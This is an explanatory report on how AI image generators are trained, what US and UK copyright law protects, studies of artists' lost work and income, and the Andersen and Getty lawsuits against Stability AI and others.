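# Copyright law, licensed training data and the effect of AI image generators on artists

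## How image generators are trained and what copyright protects

An AI image generator is a program that makes pictures from a written description or from other pictures. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E are among the best known. They learn from pictures and their captions, which are called training data. The largest collections hold billions of pictures that developers took from the web. Most of the people who made those pictures did not agree to this use or earn anything from it. The generators now produce illustrations, concept art and stock photographs within seconds, in competition with the same people.

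Many artists who object to image generators have turned to copyright law, which lets the owner of a creative work control who copies it. Others look to generators trained only on pictures that are used with permission or are no longer under copyright. Whether either approach can reduce the lasting economic harm depends on what developers do with pictures and which parts of a picture the law protects. Artists have brought many of the leading lawsuits in the United States, so American law matters most.

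### From web pictures to a working generator

A developer starts by gathering pictures with captions. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, reported training its model on a filtered set of two billion such pairs, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The pairs came from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes lists of the web addresses of pictures, along with the text found beside each one. LAION's staff began with about 50 billion pairs and removed 90% of them, including tiny pictures and pictures that did not match their captions. They downloaded the pictures to filter them and then discarded the copies, so anyone who trains on the list has to download the pictures again.

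Each image a developer downloads for training is legally a copy, and so is each resized or converted version the developer stores. The U.S. Copyright Office finds that building a training dataset "clearly" involves the owner's right of reproduction, and that deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying.

Next comes the learning itself. A generator is a neural network: a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Most generators learn by a method called diffusion, which Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, describe as the dominant one for making pictures from text. The developer's software takes a training picture and adds random noise to it in small steps. Treating the picture as a list of pixel values between −1 and 1, one step is

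x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_{t−1} is the picture before the step, x_t is the picture after it, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t is a small number that sets the amount of noise. If β_t is 0.01, the step keeps 99.5% of each pixel value and adds noise with a typical size of 0.1. After a thousand such steps, less than 1% of the original signal remains, and the picture looks like television static.

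The network receives a picture with noise added, along with its caption, and has to predict the noise. The software measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next picture. After enough repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and a user's words and remove a little predicted noise at a time until it produces a picture that fits the words. The network learns from the captions which words go with which visual features. If an artist's name appears in many captions, the network learns to associate that name with the style of those pictures.

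Developers have varied this method. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which saves much computing, and its third version takes a straighter path from noise to image. The first DALL·E instead predicted a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Image Generation Models*, a technical history, Shirvani (2026) credits the field's progress to better algorithms, more computing and the supply of image-text pairs from the internet and social media. The newer methods all still require copying pictures before learning from them.

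Training makes further copies, because the developer moves the dataset to fast storage and loads the pictures into memory in batches. The batches may be too short-lived to count as copies under copyright law, since one appeals court has held that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was not long enough. This makes little difference when the stored dataset is already a copy.

It is harder to say whether the finished weights contain copies. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the U.S. Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes, while the pictures used to train it take up about 80,000. That is roughly two bytes of weights per picture, far too little to store them all. Yet researchers who typed in the name "Ann Graham Lotz" got back a portrait almost identical to one in the training data. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper reconcile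 these facts by arguing that the patterns a model learns can be very general or very specific, and that a sufficiently specific pattern is the picture itself. Duplicates in the dataset make this more likely. The Copyright Office considers weights a copy only of works that the model has memorised to a substantial degree. Anyone who later copies weights containing such works may infringe too.

Finally, the developer sells access to the generator as an online service or publishes the weights for anyone to download. The operator of a service can block requests, as OpenAI did when it designed DALL·E 3 to refuse pictures in the style of a living artist. A developer that has published its weights cannot block requests, and users can train the model further on a few dozen pictures by one artist. In either case the output may itself be a copy, and users have obtained near-exact copies of film stills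 and images of well-known characters from commercial generators.

A copy in the legal sense may therefore exist at four points: the download, the stored dataset, the weights and the output. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* divides the process into eight stages and warns against judging any stage alone. For instance, whether an output is lawful can depend on how the dataset was assembled years earlier.

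### Expression, ideas and style

Copyright in a picture arises as soon as the artist fixes it on paper or in a file, if the picture shows a minimum of creativity. It normally lasts for the artist's life plus seventy years. It gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce, adapt, distribute and publicly display the work. To win a lawsuit, the owner must prove that they own the copyright and that the other side copied original elements of the work.

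Copyright protects expression, the particular way a work carries out an idea, but not the idea itself. The US Supreme Court drew this line in 1879 in *Baker v. Selden*, a dispute over a book about bookkeeping. The Court explained that copyright in a treatise on perspective, for example, would not give its author control over drawing in perspective. Congress later wrote the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act. In a more recent case, a photographer who had posed Michael Jordan in a balletic leap could not stop others from photographing Jordan leaping in the same manner.

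Style is hard to classify under copyright law, which protects expression but not ideas. In *Copyrighting Style*, Buccafusco (2025) imagines a painter, Leo, who learns to paint light and shadow as an older artist, Frida, does, and then paints his own hometown, which she never saw. In a second version, Leo asks an AI model for the same scene "in the style of" Frida. American courts have split about evenly on whether style is protected expression or an unprotected idea, and Buccafusco thinks both sides are right. An artist's choices of line and colour are plainly part of how a picture expresses something, but a copyright in Impressionism would have shut out every later Impressionist.

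Saul Steinberg won the best-known decision for the artist's side in 1987, after suing over a film poster modelled on his *New Yorker* cover of a world that shrinks away beyond Manhattan. The judge found infringement and called style "one ingredient of 'expression'". The case offers less to other artists than that phrase suggests, because the poster had copied the cover's composition as well as its style, including the bird's-eye layout, the band of blue sky and the red horizon. Buccafusco adds that copyright attaches to single works, not to an artist's whole output. He proposes that a defendant should be liable only for taking both the expressive features of a work and its subject, a test under which Leo wins in both versions.

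The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024) reaches a similar conclusion: the law "does not protect artistic style as a separate element of a work". An imitation can still infringe if it also reproduces protected parts of a specific picture. Some writers want the law to protect style itself. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026), in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, argues for doing this by analogy with the copyright in buildings, or through the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's identity. One reason it gives is reputation, since viewers will connect an imitation with the artist even when the artist would have refused the subject. In comments to the Office, Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to such proposals on the grounds that later artists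 need styles to build on. That objection is strong for artists themselves, most of whom learned by imitation.

### The owner may not be the artist

Copyright often belongs to someone other than the person who drew the picture. Under the Copyright Act, an employer counts as the author of what employees make as part of their jobs, so a staff artist at a game studio usually owns none of that work. Freelancers own the copyright at first, but many clients ask them to sign it over. Photographers and illustrators who supply stock libraries, which sell ready-made pictures, commonly keep their copyright and grant the library a broad licence that it can pass on to its customers. Whether such a licence covers AI training depends on its wording.

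The U.S. Copyright Office expects direct licensing of training data to work best with companies that control large, well-labelled catalogues, such as the big stock photography firms. One contract with such a firm costs far less to arrange than a hundred thousand contracts with individual artists. The firm bargains with the developer, and the artists receive whatever the firm's own terms provide.

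### Fair use

Copying without permission is lawful in the United States if it is fair use, and the party that copied has to prove that it was. Courts weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use: whether the copying serves a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", and whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the work: imaginative works such as paintings get stronger protection than factual ones.
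3. The amount taken: how much of the work the user copied, and whether the purpose required that much.
4. The effect on the market: whether the copying harms the sales or value of the original, including fees that its owner could have charged for a licence.

No formula combines the four fair use factors. The Copyright Office's 2025 study finds points both for and against AI developers. It says that training on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). Copying whole pictures counts against a developer, though less so if little of what it copied reaches the public. Under the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the study recognises lost sales, lost licence fees and, more controversially, market dilution, the theory that a flood of competing AI works is a harm even when none of them copies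 the original.

Courts need not follow these opinions. The study came out as an unfinished "pre-publication" version, one day after the Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress and one day before it reportedly dismissed the head of the Copyright Office. A July 2025 note from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report*, left open whether the study would stand as official policy. Judges have since begun to rule on training.

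### Five complaints, one illustrator

Public argument about AI and art tends to combine five complaints: use without consent, use without pay, imitation of a named artist, copying of a particular work, and displacement, which is the loss of commissions, sales or jobs because buyers use AI output instead. An invented illustrator, Hanna Brandt, can help distinguish them. She paints animals in watercolour and has 400 paintings on her website. Years ago, she made another 60 as an employee of a greeting-card company. A developer downloads all 460, with captions that name her, and trains a generator on them.

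Copyright, by its terms, covers consent. The developer copied Brandt's 400 paintings without asking, which infringed her rights unless it was fair use. The card company owns the other 60 and may license them to the developer over her objections.

Payment is separate from consent. A law could require developers to pay Brandt a set fee for each use without asking her permission, and she could consent without pay by putting her paintings under an open licence. Copyright includes no general right to payment. Owners can make money from it because they can refuse permission, which lets them sell licences or sue for damages, but if training is fair use, the developer owes nothing. Katherine Lee and others pointed out in comments to the U.S. Copyright Office that the reasoning about fair use can be circular. A market for training licences counts in the owner's favour under the fourth fair use factor,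 but no such market will grow if developers may lawfully train without a licence.

Suppose a user asks for "a badger reading, in the style of Hanna Brandt" and receives a picture that she never painted. Such imitations can harm artists. One commenter told the U.S. Copyright Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. Copyright gives Brandt no direct remedy unless the picture reproduces protected parts of one of her paintings. She might have a stronger claim under trademark and unfair-competition law if someone sells the picture as her work, or under the right of publicity. The Office leaves open the possibility that training a system on an artist's own works in order to imitate them could support an infringement claim, which would be based on the copying of those works rather than on the resemblance.

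An artist's copyright claim is strongest when an output copies a particular work. Suppose Brandt's most popular painting, a fox in a red rowing boat, appears on so many calendars and mugs that the dataset holds hundreds of copies of it. The generator may have memorised the painting, and a user who asks for a fox in a boat may get a near copy. Brandt would then have a good case, but she will not have many like it because, as the U.S. Copyright Office accepts, most outputs contain no protected expression from the training data.

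In a case of displacement, a publisher that used to commission six covers a year from Brandt now types "watercolour hedgehog, soft light" into a generator and picks from the results. The prompt does not include her name, and the hedgehog resembles none of her paintings. Copyright gives her no right to the commission, just as it would give her no claim against a human rival who took the job with similar watercolours. Her lost income can enter a lawsuit only as evidence of market harm under the fourth fair use factor, and lawyers dispute whether such harm counts. Removing her work from the training data would probably not bring the commissions back, because her 460 paintings are only about one in four million of the images in a dataset of two billion pairs, and a generator trained without them would produce much the same hedgehog.

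Copyright might also help artists indirectly. If all copyright owners could refuse to let their work be used for training at the same time, generators might become scarcer, worse or more expensive, and some buyers would return to artists. Developers and their investors have predicted something like this. Stability AI told the Copyright Office it was "doubtful" that generative AI would be possible without fair use, and the investment firm a16z wrote that copyright liability would "kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. Both had an interest in saying so, and generators trained on licensed images, such as Adobe Firefly, are evidence against the stronger claim that generative AI would be impossible without fair use.

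### Three tests for any remedy

A lawsuit, settlement, licensed product, open dataset or new law can resolve one of Brandt's complaints without helping with the others. Three questions help identify which complaint it resolves.

A copyright ruling reduces displacement only if some buyer who would have used AI output hires an artist or buys an artist's picture instead. A ruling that penalizes copying a picture of a fox may not affect a generated picture of a hedgehog.

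Money may go to a studio, a stock library, a law firm or an artist, and even a large total can leave each person with very little when thousands share it. The useful comparison is between an artist's share and the income that artist has lost.

If developers learn to prevent memorisation, their models will produce fewer near-copies of training images, and so fewer of the legal claims that copyright handles best. As the models improve, their pictures may also displace more of artists' work. Any payment or restriction that depends on developers needing new human-made pictures will weaken if they need fewer of them.

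## Evidence that image generators cost artists work and income

When a publisher uses a generator instead of commissioning a cover, nobody records the illustrator's lost commission. Economists therefore compare a market that AI images entered on a known date with a similar market that AI images had not entered. The clearest comparison so far comes from a large online marketplace for stock images.

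### A stock-image marketplace that admitted AI images

In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would let people sell AI images, and the rule took effect six months later. Sellers had to label these images and could not offer them as "editorial" pictures, a category that covers news and anything showing a real brand. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses that exception to study the effect of the rule. It covers about 3.3 million images by some 62,000 sellers, grouped by 1,841 search terms. Of these terms, 395 were brands such as Starbucks, where AI images remained banned. The rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball", where AI images could now compete.

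The researchers then compared the changes in the two groups, which economists call difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose sales of human-made pictures fell by 35% for ordinary terms and by 5% for brands. A weak advertising market would have hurt both groups, so the researchers would attribute only the difference of 30 percentage points to AI images. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, as they had before the announcement.

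Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the newest estimates from this marketplace:

| Change due to the new policy | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 pictures that buyers would otherwise have bought, they bought about 182, of which about 72 were made without AI. Human sellers lost more than a quarter of their sales even though the market grew. The figures differ between drafts, and the tables in the 2025 version imply that total sales rose by about 48% while sales of human-made pictures fell by about 32%.

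Buyers gained from the change. Using software that rates images, Goldberg estimates that average quality rose by 10%. Among human-made pictures it rose by 2%, probably because weaker human sellers left. But the AI images tend to resemble one another, which may limit the value of having so many more of them. Human sellers have responded by moving into niches.

Sales of human-made pictures fell by nearly the same proportion as the number of people selling them, so the average remaining seller sold about as many pictures as the average seller had before. Those who stayed may still have lost sales, because losing the weakest sellers should have raised the average.

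The 29% fall in human sellers may overstate the number of lost livelihoods. A photographer who switched entirely to AI images counts as a lost human seller, even if she now earns more. Other sellers may have turned to brand pictures, which would make ordinary terms look worse by comparison. The study probably understates other losses. A buyer who cancels a subscription and uses Midjourney directly may reduce sales in both groups, and the comparison misses any loss they share.

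Human sellers also began to leave before the new rule took effect. In the six months after the announcement, their number fell by about 16% relative to the brand markets, and their sales by about 13%. Competition from AI images on the marketplace can hardly explain this. Some sellers may have left in anticipation of the rule, and some buyers may already have been using generators elsewhere.

The losses differed by subject. Fewer human sellers left the markets for stock pictures of recognisable people, which require a signed release from the model. That release is harder to supply for a figure that a generator has invented. Goldberg and Lam found that production in small niche markets shifted almost completely to AI.

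The study compares markets with AI images to markets without them, so the 28% loss measures competition from AI images in general, whether or not the generators were trained with permission. A generator trained only on licensed pictures might have caused the same loss.

A second study, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), found a similar decline in artists' activity on Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Among artists who had not adopted AI as a main tool, illustrators uploaded significantly less after the launch of a prominent image generator. Comic artists changed less, since a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next. Illustrators who drew characters from series such as Pokémon cut back most where AI pictures of the same series were most common, which makes a general loss of interest in the site a less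 likely explanation for the decline. Viewers also bookmarked fewer of the illustrations. Many artists on such sites depend on attention to find customers, though bookmarks are not themselves income.

### Jobs on freelance platforms

Illustrators and designers who work on commission sell their time to clients and may never deal with a stock library. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs, from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL·E 2 appeared in April 2022 and Midjourney in July, freelancers who offered design, image editing and art took 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations.

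The average freelancer in the study made about $200 a month on Upwork, so a loss of 5.2% comes to roughly $10 a month. Writers lost almost the same proportions of jobs and earnings after ChatGPT launched. An earlier draft of the study put the losses for image work higher, at 3.7% of jobs and 9.4% of earnings. CoBS Insights' *AI tools cause a decline in freelancer work and income* (2023) reported those figures, which the 2024 version replaced.

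Hui and colleagues compared freelancers on several signs of quality, including past earnings, success rate and hourly rate, and found that the better ones lost at least as much as the others. Perhaps a cheap generator narrows the gap between an expert and a beginner, so clients see less reason to pay for the expert. The researchers could not test this explanation because they had no data on who was using AI.

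They also collected the freelancers' profiles only once, in April 2023. Anyone who had already closed an account is missing, and those may be the people who lost most. The study could also overstate losses, because a designer who lost work on Upwork may have found some elsewhere. However, the researchers cite earlier evidence that few freelancers use several platforms at once.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) uses a different measure, the number of jobs clients posted, and finds much larger effects. It analyses 1.2 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. The comparison group was data entry, audio and video work, which the generators of the time could not easily do. Relative to that group, posts for graphic design fell by about 18% in the year after the image generators appeared, and posts for 3D modelling fell by about 16%. Writing posts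 fell by 30% after ChatGPT's release.

These findings do not contradict the small losses on Upwork. As few as a quarter of the posts led to a hire, so if clients first stopped posting the jobs they were least likely to fill, the number of posts would fall faster than the amount of work. When some freelancers give up, those who remain can also divide the remaining jobs among themselves, so the average amount of work per person falls less.

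Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) objects that job posts were already declining before the AI tools arrived. That is a problem for a simple before-and-after comparison, but less of a problem for Demirci and colleagues, who found that image jobs and the comparison jobs had been moving in parallel before then. However, their comparison for image work involves only five kinds of job, and one of the alternative statistical methods shows almost no fall in 3D modelling.

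The raw totals are another reason for caution. Graphic design's share of all posts rose from 22.2% before the generators to 24.3% afterwards, and the comparison jobs' share grew at nearly the same rate, from 12.2% to 13.5%. The main calculation gives each country the same weight, however few posts it has, which may explain why the estimated fall is so much larger than these totals suggest. Demirci and colleagues report that their results also hold when they pool the countries, but the size of the effect is still less certain than its direction.

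Both teams studied the first generation of popular image tools, which produced far less reliable pictures than current models do. Later research on freelancers has focused on text. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing and translation fell, especially for short jobs. It also cites Yiu and colleagues, who found that freelancers bid on fewer jobs, spread their applications differently, and in some cases left the platform.

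### What artists report

Surveys can cover what platform data miss, such as private clients, salaried jobs and work that artists turn down. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026, including illustrators, graphic designers, concept artists and 3D artists. Three quarters made their living mainly through art. The researchers recruited 35 of the respondents at a convention or through trusted artists. The other 343 answered a call on social media and had to show a portfolio or similar proof that they were professionals.

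Of those who answered, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, and 43% reported no effect. Three quarters said their jobs or client base had become less secure, and one art director and concept artist reported being fired. 90% saw fewer opportunities to earn, and a third said clients or employers now expected faster work.

Half of the respondents reported lower income, which is a serious finding, but it does not show how much each person lost or how many artists overall lost income. The invitation described the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which Jiang and colleagues accept may have attracted people with strong, negative views. It spread partly through the first author's own network, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. Artists can also misjudge the cause of a fall in income, since clients who stop commissioning work rarely explain why.

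Survey results depend heavily on who is sampled. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 85% of respondents never used generative AI in their work. Adobe, which sells AI image tools, surveyed 16,000 creators in eight countries and found that 86% did use it, according to *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026). The two surveys almost certainly sampled different populations.

A far larger survey in Japan found a smaller loss. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 88.6% of nearly 25,000 online respondents saw the technology as a threat to their livelihood, but only about a tenth had lost income. This survey, too, depended on who chose to respond, but its results suggest that fear of AI is a poor measure of its effects. Those who had lost income said that clients wanted lower fees and shorter deadlines, often with the use of AI tools as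 a condition, and that some clients had stopped hiring them.

Interviews give some detail on how AI affects individual artists' work and pay. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI tools, and seven said that AI was replacing work. One designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took 15 minutes. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) follows digital painters in China over five years. Of the 14 with records for 2025, five reported lower salaries, fewer openings or unemployment. One said that people in the industry were being offered half the previous pay, with AI expected to make up the difference. These samples are too small to establish how common such cases are, but they suggest that artists' pay can fall even when they keep their jobs, which a count of lost work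 would miss.

### Employment figures

National statistics cover many more people than any survey of artists, and so far they show less damage. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found that AI was changing what US artists did at work more than it was eliminating their jobs. The people he studied used it mostly to find ideas and for supporting tasks. In a later summary for the polling company Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he reports little evidence so far of a broad fall in artists' earnings.

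The government data described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) run from 2017 through 2024, so they cannot show how graphic designers have fared in 2025 or 2026. One of the sources, a U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, also leaves out the self-employed, the group covered by the freelance studies. Another source, the Census Bureau's household survey, includes them, but a broad average can still hide a steep loss among illustrators if other artists do well. Companies also usually take longer to cut staff than to stop hiring freelancers.

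Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job adverts for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, though Adobe is an interested party. "Creative professionals" is a wide category, and seven months is too short to separate a trend from seasonal hiring. An advert for someone to direct AI tools also does little to help an illustrator who no longer gets commissions. Adobe itself notes that passable AI work is taking over smaller projects such as social media posts, and that clients want some work sooner.

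### Artists who gain

Some artists benefit from using image generators. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) found that artists who used them produced more work, and that other artists may rate that work more favourably. Over time, the users' best work became more novel, although their average work became less so.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied illustrators working with AI and found that AI let them reach a higher quality in any given amount of time, but 36% of them ended up with worse pictures. The researchers attribute this to motivation. With AI, extra time soon brought little further improvement, and most of this group stopped early.

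Higher output helps an artist's income only if clients pay for it. A designer who finishes a logo in 15 minutes can serve many more clients, but her competitors can do the same, and clients who know how long the work takes may offer less. On the stock marketplace, total sales rose faster than the number of sellers, so sales per seller grew by about a quarter. AI images accounted for all of the increase. Some of their sellers were probably photographers and illustrators who had adopted AI tools, but the published totals do not show how many were newcomers.

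AI has also created demand for people to fix its images. Financial News' *Images Created by AI 'Not Great'* (2025) describes Lisa Karstens, a freelance designer in Spain who lost work to AI and then found clients who wanted her to repair faulty AI images. Such jobs may become rarer as generators make fewer mistakes.

Other artists gain by avoiding AI. One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers, who valued handmade things. Several others said they chose clients who wanted no AI, and that many conventions ban it from the areas where artists sell their work. Avoiding AI may support a good living for artists whose buyers care how a picture was made, but it is less promising for someone who illustrates instruction leaflets.

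### How much is known about long-term harm

Losses grew over the periods studied, though the freelance data end in 2023 and the first marketplace study's data in 2024. Demirci and colleagues estimate that posts for image work fell about 13% up to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 17% over the full year. They attribute the difference to the gradual adoption of image tools, though ChatGPT may also have contributed. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui's team explains that it had only six to eight months of data after each launch and that the declines were still deepening at the end. The team expects better models and wider use to add to the losses.

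Early figures also leave out later market adjustments. Makridis compares generative AI with digital music, which destroyed much of the trade in CDs before musicians adapted through concerts and streaming. The comparison is only partly reassuring for illustrators, because few of them have an audience that would pay to see them work live.

In the long term, image generators could also harm people who never enter the profession. An illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues described younger artists giving up because they saw no future in art. Adobe, by contrast, reports that about twelve million Americans are training for creative work. If beginners can no longer get the small commissions they used to learn from, the effect on the number of experienced artists would take years to appear, and none of these studies was long enough to detect it.

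The evidence of short-term harm is fairly strong, since different researchers found losses on a stock marketplace, an art-sharing site and two freelance platforms. The long-term effect on artists' livelihoods is still largely unknown, because none of these studies tracks individual artists' total income over several years, including those who have left the profession. It is also unclear whether the 28% loss of sales on the stock marketplace will grow much larger.

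## Lawsuits by artists, Getty Images and film studios

Artists, photography companies and film studios have sued the developers of image generators. They own different things and rely on different parts of the law, so a win for a film studio may not help an illustrator. As of mid-October 2026, no judge in the cases described here had ruled on whether training an image generator on copied pictures is fair use. Judges have so far dealt with narrower questions, such as whether a trained model can itself be a copy.

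### The artists' class action

*Andersen v. Stability AI* was the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist, found in 2022 that typing her name into Stable Diffusion produced new comics in her style. The imitations were imperfect but had the signature elements of her work, according to an article in JIPEL, a law journal at New York University. Andersen and several other artists sued in federal court in California in January 2023.

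Eight artists now lead the case, including the fantasy painters Gerald Brom and Grzegorz Rutkowski. They want to represent every artist in the same position, a class they estimate to number in the millions in the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), a progress report that both sides filed with the court. The four defendants are Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion; Runway, which allegedly helped to train version 1.5; Midjourney, which runs its own generator; and DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work. DeviantArt built a generator called DreamUp on top of Stable Diffusion but did not train a model itself.

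| Claim | What the artists allege | Position after August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in training | The developers copied their pictures without permission | Continues |
| The model as a copy | Stable Diffusion contains their pictures in another form, so the model itself infringes | Continues, after a dismissal in 2023 |
| Inducement | Stability and Runway released a tool that leads its users to infringe | Continues |
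| Credit lines | Stability removed signatures and watermarks in training | Dismissed |
| Unjust enrichment | The companies profited unfairly from the artists' work | Dismissed, with permission to try again |
| Endorsement and trade dress | Midjourney imitated their styles and implied that they approved | Continues |

The judge, William Orrick, first ruled on the complaint in October 2023. He let the artists pursue the claim that Stability had copied their pictures for training but dismissed much of the rest, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman explains. The dismissed claims included the argument that Stable Diffusion was an unlawful adaptation of the artists' work because it held compressed copies of billions of pictures. Orrick let the artists rewrite the complaint and told them to explain how Midjourney had used their work.

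The new version had better evidence that the model contains copies. The artists cited research by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and others, who had got Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce near-copies of some of its training images. According to JIPEL, Orrick also noted a boast by Stability's chief executive that a two-gigabyte file could "recreate" any picture from a 100,000-gigabyte collection, although so small a file could not literally do this.

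In August 2024 the judge revived the claim that the model is itself a copy. He said the claim could proceed at that stage even if the model contained the artists' pictures "as algorithmic or mathematical representations". He compared this to a film, which is the same work on videotape as on any other medium. The claim that Stability and Runway infringe by distributing the model also depends on whether it in some sense contains the pictures.

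The inducement claim also survived. Stability argued that nobody had accused it of promoting Stable Diffusion as a tool for infringement, and that any copies the model produced resulted from a glitch. Orrick found it plausible that the model "was created to facilitate that infringement by design" and left the question to be decided later, on the evidence.

These rulings are a limited victory for the artists. When deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether they would support a valid claim. The artists still have to prove those facts, and Orrick has not yet considered fair use. At this stage, Stability and Runway did not contest the basic claim about copying in training.

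Two of the claims that failed could have helped artists whose work a model never reproduces. A US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to remove information that identifies a work's author, such as a signature or a watermark. The artists argued that Stability had done this in training. Orrick held that the law applies only to someone who removes the information from an identical copy of the work, so the claim could not be used against a new comic that imitates Andersen's style. The artists have since dropped what was left of the claim. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that in August 2026 another California judge dismissed a 3D artist's similar suit against Meta but gave the artist a chance to correct it.

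The unjust enrichment claim would have let the artists seek a share of the companies' gains on grounds of fairness. Orrick held that it covered the same conduct as the copyright claims, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims of that kind. An artist who sues to be paid for the use of their work in training must therefore win under copyright law or bring a claim based on some other wrong.

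### Claims about style

The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. One concerns trade dress, which is the overall look of a product when buyers can recognize the maker by it, as with the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. The artists argue that their distinctive styles identify their work in the same way and that Midjourney misappropriates those styles when it generates imitations. The other claim is for false endorsement. The artists say Midjourney led people to believe they had approved of its product.

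Midjourney's chief executive had posted a long list of artists, including the plaintiffs, whose styles the generator could imitate. Judge Orrick held that the plaintiffs could try to prove that this list misled customers. He also let their trade dress claim continue, based on their descriptions of their styles and their account of how the software links names to visual features.

Trademark law appeals to artists because copyright does not protect a style apart from particular works. However, trademark law exists to prevent confusion, so the artists will have to show that buyers recognise the style as the mark of one source and are likely to be misled by the imitation. A person who types a prompt into Midjourney usually knows that a machine made the result. Confusion is more plausible when someone sells the picture, but then the seller may be more to blame than Midjourney.

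These claims would also favour artists who are already famous. Many viewers can recognise a Sarah Andersen comic, but Hanna Brandt, the invented illustrator who paints animals in watercolour, would find it much harder to prove that the public connects her style with her alone. If a publisher never types her name in a prompt, she has no evidence of a false endorsement either. Even if the artists won all of these claims, Midjourney might only have to take down the list and refuse prompts that contain artists' names.

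### What the delay costs artists

On 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, four years and eight months after Andersen sued. At that hearing he will consider whether to certify the class, which would allow the eight artists to represent the others. He will also consider motions for summary judgment, which allow a judge to decide an issue without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. He may rule on fair use when he decides those motions.

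A February order had already moved the hearing from November 2026 to February 2027. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the judge wrote this time, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." The trial, once set for September 2026 and later for April 2027, now has no date.

The artists asked for both postponements, and Stability opposed the second. In January 2026 the artists told the court that they had struggled to find a qualified machine-learning expert who would testify, and that Stability had given them about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 files, without an index. Stability replied that it had handed over the data as it normally keeps it. The defendants blamed the artists for the slow pace, and Runway accused the artists' lawyers of repeatedly putting off discussions about documents.

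Artists receive nothing from the case in the meantime. The studies of freelance platforms found losses within months of a generator's launch, so a ruling in late 2027 would come too late for many of the people who lost work first. Stable Diffusion 1.5 will also be about five years old by the hearing, so an order to stop distributing it would remove little competition from the market. A ruling on how Stability trained it could still matter for newer models if their developers used similar methods.

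Other courts may settle the main questions first. In February 2026 ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, listed six cases expected to reach a fair use ruling before *Andersen*, most of them about writing or music. Orrick doesn't have to follow another trial judge, but an appeals court decision about books or songs could bind him. A rule based on evidence about how chatbots affect novels or music generators affect recordings may then apply to illustrators.

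The artists also risk being denied class certification, which requires that class members' claims share enough legal and factual questions. The defendants say that individual differences will dominate. If Orrick agrees, each artist will have to sue alone, and few freelancers can afford to examine 100 terabytes of data.

### Getty's case in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs and illustrations to publishers and advertisers, sued Stability in England in January 2023. It accused the company of taking millions of pictures from its websites to train Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted using at least some of them, but Getty had dropped its claim that this training infringed its copyright by the end of the trial in June 2025.

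Getty could not sustain its claim about training because UK copyright law covers copying that takes place in the UK, and Getty could not show that any of the training had happened there. Stait, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) report in *A win for AI developers?* that two months before the trial, the court refused to let Getty add new allegations about work in the UK. Stability's witnesses then testified that nobody had downloaded training datasets onto computers there.

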